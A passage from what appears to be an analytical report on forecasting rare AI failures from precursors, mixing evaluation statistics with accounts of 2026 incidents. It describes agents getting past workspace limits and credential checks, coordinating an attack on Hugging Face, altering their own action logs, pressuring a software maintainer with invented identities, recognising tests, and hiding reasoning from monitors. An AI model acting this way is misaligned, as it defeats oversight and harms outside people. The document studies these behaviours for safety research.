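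The next table compares the two models on these and other measures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the data-falsification test. The last row concerns a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use. Those figures come from AISI's simulations, as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

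| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mild flags in replayed coding tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Serious flags in the same tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Someone who used the first four rows to forecast the fifth would have expected Astra to carry out fewer attacks than Sol, but Astra carried out more than four times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The fifth row also counts completed attacks, so it may partly reflect Astra's greater skill. But skill affects real harm too, so a forecast that ignores it will be too low for a more capable model.

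### What came before the incidents of 2026

Several serious incidents in 2026 make it possible to look for precursors outside purpose-built tests. The table shows which figures needed for a forecast are available.

| Episode | Seen beforehand | Total exposures | Share that progressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, reported in July | Nothing in the tests before internal use | Not published | Unknown |
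| Hugging Face attack, July | Unauthorised communication between agents; administrator access | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 of 1,200, but not independently |
| AISI's cyber exercise, July | AISI reported no earlier case | 122 runs | Perhaps 1 run in 10, depending on the definition |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results in internal tests | Not published | Unknown, since OpenAI did not release it |

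OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past the limits on its workspace, then posted its results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only within the company. The benchmark's instructions were to publish, so the conflict may partly explain what the model did.

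In a second case, an automated check blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the check. It openly explained the disguise in its comments to the user. Conflicting instructions do not explain this behaviour. The case would count under a definition that included persistence after a refusal, but not under one that required concealment from people.

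OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed either problem. OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious circumvention. It did not publish the number of runs, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Because OpenAI intervened, nobody can know how many of these cases would have ended in serious harm, just as doctors who stop a drug early cannot know how severe the injury would have become.

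The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had clearer warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

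OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on unauthorised boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability and erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next day, and by 11 July hundreds were attacking Hugging Face.

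In hindsight, the administrator access in June looks like a precursor. It was unauthorised and involved the same service that agents later used to organise, although OpenAI had installed a fresh copy in between. But a search that starts from a disaster finds only the warnings that came before it. To learn how often such a warning leads to an attack, investigators would also need to examine the training runs and evaluations in which agents did something similar and no attack followed.

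The counts within the incident look more promising at first. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, which would give a progression fraction of 58 percent. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent took part.

However, these agents did not act independently. Once one agent had found a way in and shared it, the others abandoned their own projects to help. The 700 participants are like patients at a single clinic who all caught the same virus, so for a forecast the attack counts as close to one event. If OpenAI had repeated the exercise, there might have been no attack, or one involving every agent on the board. A large group of agents also stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, so nobody knows how much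 further they would have gone.

Concealment was also common. At least 20 percent of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent made small successful alterations. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their methods, although OpenAI was not using one that did. During the attack, concealment could have added little to a forecast of whether an individual agent would take part, because nearly every agent on the board did, and finding the board was therefore sufficient warning.

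The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve by the intended method, which gave many agents a strong push towards cheating. Another possible explanation is that the agents' training had encouraged collaboration in some settings, as one OpenAI researcher noted. But neither is a good reason to leave the attack out of a count, because the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and went ahead.

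The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine what in training causes such behaviour and whether agents would do worse, which could take weeks or months. An evaluator would need to know both to estimate a progression fraction.

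*Incident Report* gives a much better total for AISI's own incident, which occurred during 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. The 19 actions in 122 runs amount to 16 per 100 runs, but only 10 runs, or 8 percent, contained any. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent), and one was among Sol's 35 (3 percent). The other five models had none in 44 runs. An average across all seven models therefore describes Mythos 5 badly, much as the average fatality rate of Hy's law cases describes flutamide badly.

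In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. If sustained deception of a real person is the severe event, one of the 10 runs reached it. That rate resembles the one in Hy's law only by coincidence, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. Even this interval is too narrow, because some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

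If the severe event is lasting harm, the count is zero out of 10, and the upper bound is 26 percent. The count is zero largely because the maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it. With a less careful maintainer, the agent's same behaviour could have ended in serious harm. An evaluator who wanted to forecast harm would have to estimate two chances separately: that the agent tries something harmful, and that people catch it.

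AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the exercise without leaving its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions, so the misconfiguration does not fully explain the behaviour or justify excluding the misconfigured runs. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and given no specific instruction against using the internet in this way. The rates therefore apply to those conditions and not to ordinary use. AISI could not tell when the agents recognised that they were contacting real people.

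Other disclosures give a count of incidents but no total. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 occasions when OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to photo-sharing websites. We can't tell whether that is a very high rate or a very low one without knowing how many times agents handled such images.

The summer's incidents also may not belong on one scale. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, argues that three of them are better understood as separate kinds of failure than as a single problem growing worse. If so, counting them together would be like counting hepatocellular and cholestatic injuries together. A persistent agent that publishes its results without permission may have little in common with one that deceives a stranger.

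### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These problems are similar to the two parts of the illustrative precursor, unauthorised action and concealment. Nobody has published whether the two problems occurred in the same runs, which would be more worrying than finding each separately.

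There is little public evidence. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them or give rates. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. The same change in training could have caused both this improvement and the breaches of scope, but OpenAI has not yet established the cause.

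OpenAI used the results as the FDA used the dilevalol cases, to keep a product off the market before it caused severe harm. OpenAI only had to judge that the new model was worse than the old one in ways that mattered, which did not require a numerical forecast. If OpenAI was too cautious, the downside was a delayed product, and users could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

But the decision also removed the chance to learn whether the warning was right. While fatal injuries in Portugal confirmed the warning about dilevalol, no one outside OpenAI is using GPT-6.1 Astra, so there will be no similar check on its test results.

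## Forecasting rare AI failures from a small test

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its problems appeared in tests, but rarer failures may not appear. Suppose evaluators send 3,000 queries to a model and every answer is acceptable. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion queries. To rule out a rate above 1 in a billion this way, they would need 3 billion acceptable answers.

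This calculation treats all acceptable answers alike, even if the model came close to giving a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how close the model comes to failing on each query, then using the queries with the narrowest margins to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries.

### The chance behind each answer

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that an answer to it shows a specified behaviour. If 20 of 10,000 answers show the behaviour, p is about 0.002, and a test that samples one answer will almost certainly miss it.

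Small but real probabilities like this are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 percent to 27 percent.

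Sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence. This calculation needs only one run of the model, but it doesn't count harmful answers with different wording.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has five steps:

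1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Rank the scores. The highest marks the riskiest 1/(m + 1) of all queries, the next highest marks the riskiest 2/(m + 1), and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

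The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability between 0 and 1. If p rose from 0.001 to 0.01 with ten times as many queries, continuing that pattern would soon give a probability above 1. The quantity −ln p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, and taking a second logarithm spreads the values over the whole number line, so any score on the extrapolated line converts back to a valid probability.

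The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which ln S falls almost in a straight line at high scores. They give an informal argument for this choice, but its main support is how well the forecasts work.

To find the score of the 1-in-n query, the one that only 1 query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

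−ln n = aψ + b

ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p = exp(−exp(−ψ))

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues print ln n − b in their formula, but their previous line implies ln n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a p of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by one third. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold:

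| Query | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The formula gives the same answers with a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. With the misprinted sign, it would give the 1-in-100 query a p of 0.97 instead of 0.001, so the published forecasts are very unlikely to have used that sign.

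With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores run from roughly the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. The method fits its line over that tenfold range and extends it over several more, so the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a p of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 13 percent to 4 percent. With a p of 0.02, it would rise to 29 percent.

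### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p among n queries. In the example, it is about 0.13 for 100,000 queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries with a p above some threshold. In the example, about 1 query in 47 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

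Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.0001 probability of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 percent. In the worked example, the riskiest 1,000 of 100,000 queries would produce about five bad answers on average, although the single riskiest query would probably not produce one.

Worst-query risk matters most for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one reliable query can reuse and share it. Aggregate risk is more relevant to an accident that only has to happen once to cause harm.

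### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000.

They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

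| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on all three measures, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, reports that 86 percent of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

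The straight line also underestimated the worst-query risk less often, 34 percent of the time compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword, rather than using the fixed-sentence shortcut. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an average error of 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of about three. These errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high, which limited how far off a forecast could be.

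The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the instructions that defined its role. For individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined results from ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

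All the forecasts covered at most a 1,000-fold increase in the number of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. The test queries also came from the same source as the larger sets, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model.

### When the worst queries are missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum identified two assumptions the forecast needs. The scores must keep following a straight line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest.

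The second assumption can fail even if evaluators choose queries at random. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual type that nearly always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2 percent chance of including one, but a million queries from users would contain about 20. The ten highest test scores would probably all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted perfectly to them would still greatly underestimate the risk. Any other method of extrapolating from the same scores would have the same problem.

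They found such failures with real queries. They took user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast from a small set of queries matches the results from a larger one, while discouraging any change that increases the risk. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error on new queries by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about three. These results are evidence that developers can make failures more predictable, but the training still needs examples of the rare queries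 or similar ones.

Even rewording a query can turn it from safe to risky. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rewording raised p from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A test with only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the danger.

### Estimating a small probability directly

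Extrapolation is unnecessary if evaluators can measure very small probabilities. Angell and colleagues do this for single queries with importance sampling, in which they make the rare event more common and then correct for having done so. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

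estimated p = average of [1 if harmful, 0 if not] × (chance of the answer from the original model ÷ chance from the altered model)

If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answer in 500 attempts. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

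These estimates could replace the fixed-sentence shortcut in Jones and colleagues' method. Using estimates from 30 percent of their reworded requests, Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70 percent. But this was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers. It estimates how likely prompts are to produce a behaviour and identifies the kinds of prompt that produce the most severe cases.

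The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies a related problem, in which the failure depends on a rare input instead of a rare answer to an ordinary input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small models would produce a particular word or word fragment when given random text. They knew from about 4 billion trials that the true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 trials.

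Importance sampling did best, but it searches for inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails if nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that estimate the probability from the model's internal activity. One method split that activity into two parts, treated them as independent, and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This worked better than ordinary sampling but not as well as importance sampling.

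The reason to continue with internal methods is that they might detect a failure without an example of it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1 percent of the time and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If they always occur together, it is 1 in 100. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which is hardest to check for events that nobody has seen.

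### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts made from tests with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it found was the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the rate in real conversations. OpenAI used a version of this method when it replayed Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

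The strongest test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the forecasting method after the model's release. They also analysed earlier releases in retrospect.

When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the behaviours that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the prompts. Difficult prompts can reveal how a model fails under pressure, but they poorly predict how often it fails in ordinary use.

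The simulation was less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average error was no lower. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, however, it was closer for 8. The simulation therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

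The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

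Outside researchers can try the same approach with public conversations. Forecasts based on a collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough warning about common behaviours in chat, but nobody has shown that it works for agents.

The simulation can also miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for the excess, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise only when a new model gains abilities or tools that were absent from the old conversations.

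### The same event or a worse one

Jones and colleagues' method and Hy's law both use a small test to forecast something the test did not contain. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a chosen behaviour is on rarer queries, whereas Hy's law uses one event to forecast a different, more severe one.

Suppose evaluators measure how often an agent tries to get around a refused permission. From 1,000 tasks, they could use the straight-line method to forecast its worst behaviour in 100,000 tasks. They might forecast that on one task it would try to get around the refusal 90 percent of the time. They still would not know whether any of those attempts would cause lasting harm. For that they would need a progression fraction, which they could not get by extending the line further.

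Evaluators using the straight-line method can measure a query's p by putting the query to a model 10,000 times. A doctor cannot learn a patient's chance of liver failure this way, because no patient can take the same drug 10,000 times under identical conditions. If evaluators can define the severe event precisely and measure its probability safely, they may not need a milder precursor. A written answer containing dangerous instructions meets both requirements fairly well.

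A long attack by an agent may take hundreds of steps, depend on how real people and computers respond, and succeed in many different ways. The chance of any exact sequence of actions is almost zero, so the fixed-sentence shortcut is useless, and a simulation realistic enough to measure the overall chance of an attack is hard to build. A precursor would be more useful here, provided evaluators could learn how often it leads to harm.

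Evaluators could also combine the two approaches. Suppose they use extrapolation to estimate that a precursor occurs in 1 task in a million, and the true rate could be ten times higher or lower. If they also knew that the progression fraction, the share of precursors that lead to serious harm, was one in ten, give or take a factor of three, they would forecast serious harm in 1 task in 10 million. Treating the two errors as independent gives a range from about 1 in 130 million to 1 in 800,000. For AI agents, current methods can estimate only the precursor rate, because nobody has measured the progression fraction.

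## Why an AI warning marker can stop predicting

Even if evaluators measured a progression fraction for one AI model, it might not stay accurate for long. AI models can recognise tests, and developers change the models in response to test results, which could include training them to show the warning sign less often. Neither problem arises with livers in a drug trial. Thousands of copies of a model may also share one defect, and a new model may replace them within months.

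### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness means that an AI system recognises, or behaves as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better in tests it recognises, evaluators will count too few precursors. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure 0.5 percent, a small error compared with the uncertainty in a progression fraction. If it recognises 99 percent of them, they will measure 0.01 percent, and their forecast will be too low by a factor of 100.

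In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. The training cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned the possibility of a test more often in their reasoning. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, less aware models took more covert actions, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

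Newer models show more of this awareness. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

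Still, the test awareness Astra expressed cannot easily explain its largest improvement, the fall in falsified data. If Astra recognised half of its 10,000 runs as tests, and all 17 falsifications came from the other half, the rate in that half would be only 0.34 percent, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5 percent of the runs as tests, mostly without mentioning it.

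Models sometimes recognise tests without saying so. In its safety document for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's awareness of tests and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had. Opus 4.8 improved on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but the company also noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in that model.

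Researchers can check a model's internal activity for unspoken awareness that it might be in a test. *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, reports signs of this in about 29 percent of audit transcripts. Researchers can also suppress the activity linked to this awareness and repeat the tests. If misbehaviour rises, the first count of misbehaviour was probably too low.

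*Evaluation Awareness*, another part of that summary, reports that this kind of suppression made Mythos Preview more likely to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The correction may therefore matter a lot for some precursors and hardly at all for others. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. But suppression can have side effects, and researchers cannot be sure it removed all of the awareness.

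A model can also behave worse when it believes its environment is simulated. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their scope. AISI's tests overstate the danger if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly recognises a simulation, but they may not if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulations.

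The best way so far to make tests harder for models to recognize is to build them from real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100 percent of traditional tests. Replaying an agent's work is harder because another model has to imitate the tools. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models.

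OpenAI checked whether test awareness affected its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. After it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer across all tasks. Awareness stated in the written reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but unstated awareness could still contribute.

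### Training the marker away

If a grader penalises reasoning that admits to cheating during reinforcement learning, a model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without admitting it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising visible bad reasoning can hide it while the misbehaviour continues. Similarly, the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial suppressed extra heartbeats without making patients safer.

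Suppose a model produces 1,000 visible precursors per million tasks, and 100 of them lead to harm. Training then removes 900 of the precursors but prevents only 20 of the harmful outcomes. An evaluator who still assumed that one in ten precursors leads to harm would forecast 10 harmful outcomes from the remaining 100 precursors, but there would be 80.

OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, in an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) OpenAI also disclosed that graders had accidentally seen this reasoning during some of the training of released models. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. A reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences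 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

But a marker based on reasoning can deteriorate even if nobody trains against it. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control over reasoning as reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything there. Later models have much better control. The table shows how often four models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, when the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

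| Model | Obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the quiz question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered the question correctly. Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the increase in control was not caused by any significant direct grading of the reasoning.

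Astra had 47 percent as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed coding tasks, but OpenAI's monitor may have missed more of Astra's serious actions. The monitor judged the models' reasoning, and other tests show that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less incriminating. If the monitor were 47 percent as likely to catch a serious action by Astra as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. To rule this out, an evaluator would need the monitor's detection rate for each model.

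Evaluators can detect that a marker is becoming less predictive by giving separate monitors different evidence. OpenAI compares monitors that have access to only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. In one test, it told agents to secretly carry out sabotage alongside an ordinary coding task. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading the monitor with access to only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor with access to everything. If the number of cases flagged from reasoning falls but the number flagged from actions does not, the behaviour has probably not improved.

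The best response is therefore to count actions where possible, because an agent usually has to act to cause harm. This works less well for sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work), because the actions can look like honest mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls for auditing methods that go beyond a model's written reasoning.

Choosing between versions of a model can distort a marker even if no version was trained on it. Suppose ten versions each produce an average of 10 precursors per 1,000 tasks, and a developer tests each on 1,000 tasks. The counts will differ by chance, and the lowest will average about 5.5. A developer who released that version and published its count would understate the rate by almost half. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would remove this error.

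### Copies that fail together

The failure rate per run shows how many failures to expect on average, but not whether they will happen together. Copies of one model have the same internal settings, so a faulty software update or a malicious message could make them all fail at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies every day for a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. The average is 36.5 failures a year whether or not the copies share a defect, but the pattern can be very different:

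| How failures arise | Average failures in a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of a day in that year when all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36.5 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One tenth of the risk is shared | 36.5 | Practically zero | 0.4% |
| All of the risk is shared | 36.5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If the whole risk comes from a shared defect, the company will probably go the year without a failure. Its staff might be able to repair 36 isolated failures, but a thousand on one day could overwhelm them.

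A test is also less informative when its runs are correlated. Suppose evaluators run 3,000 tasks in 30 groups of 100, and each group shares a simulated network. To estimate how many independent runs would be equally informative, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 runs are about as informative as 275 independent ones. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 92 instead of 1 in 1,000.

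Agents can also become dependent by communicating, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises like those in that incident, 43 percent of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and how to contact them. For Astra, the share was below 4 percent. In internal testing, OpenAI has also noticed communication between agents working for the same user, which these measurements do not cover.

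An evaluator can test whether failures are independent by checking whether they cluster. If 30 groups produce 30 independent failures, we would expect about one per group. If two groups had 15 failures each, that would be strong evidence of a common cause. The best response is to test agents in groups and treat each group, or a whole deployment, as one exposure. A developer can also release a model gradually, so that a defect affects a few copies before it can affect them all.

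Safeguards can share defects too. Two monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 will together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if they miss the same actions. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in many of its tests of Astra, and models from one company may well share blind spots.

### A fraction measured on the last model

OpenAI tested several models with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Contact with the board is a possible precursor, and obeying the instructions is the more serious event. The last column assumes that no agent obeyed without first making contact.

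| Model | Made contact | Obeyed the instructions | Share of contacts that progressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% | 0% |

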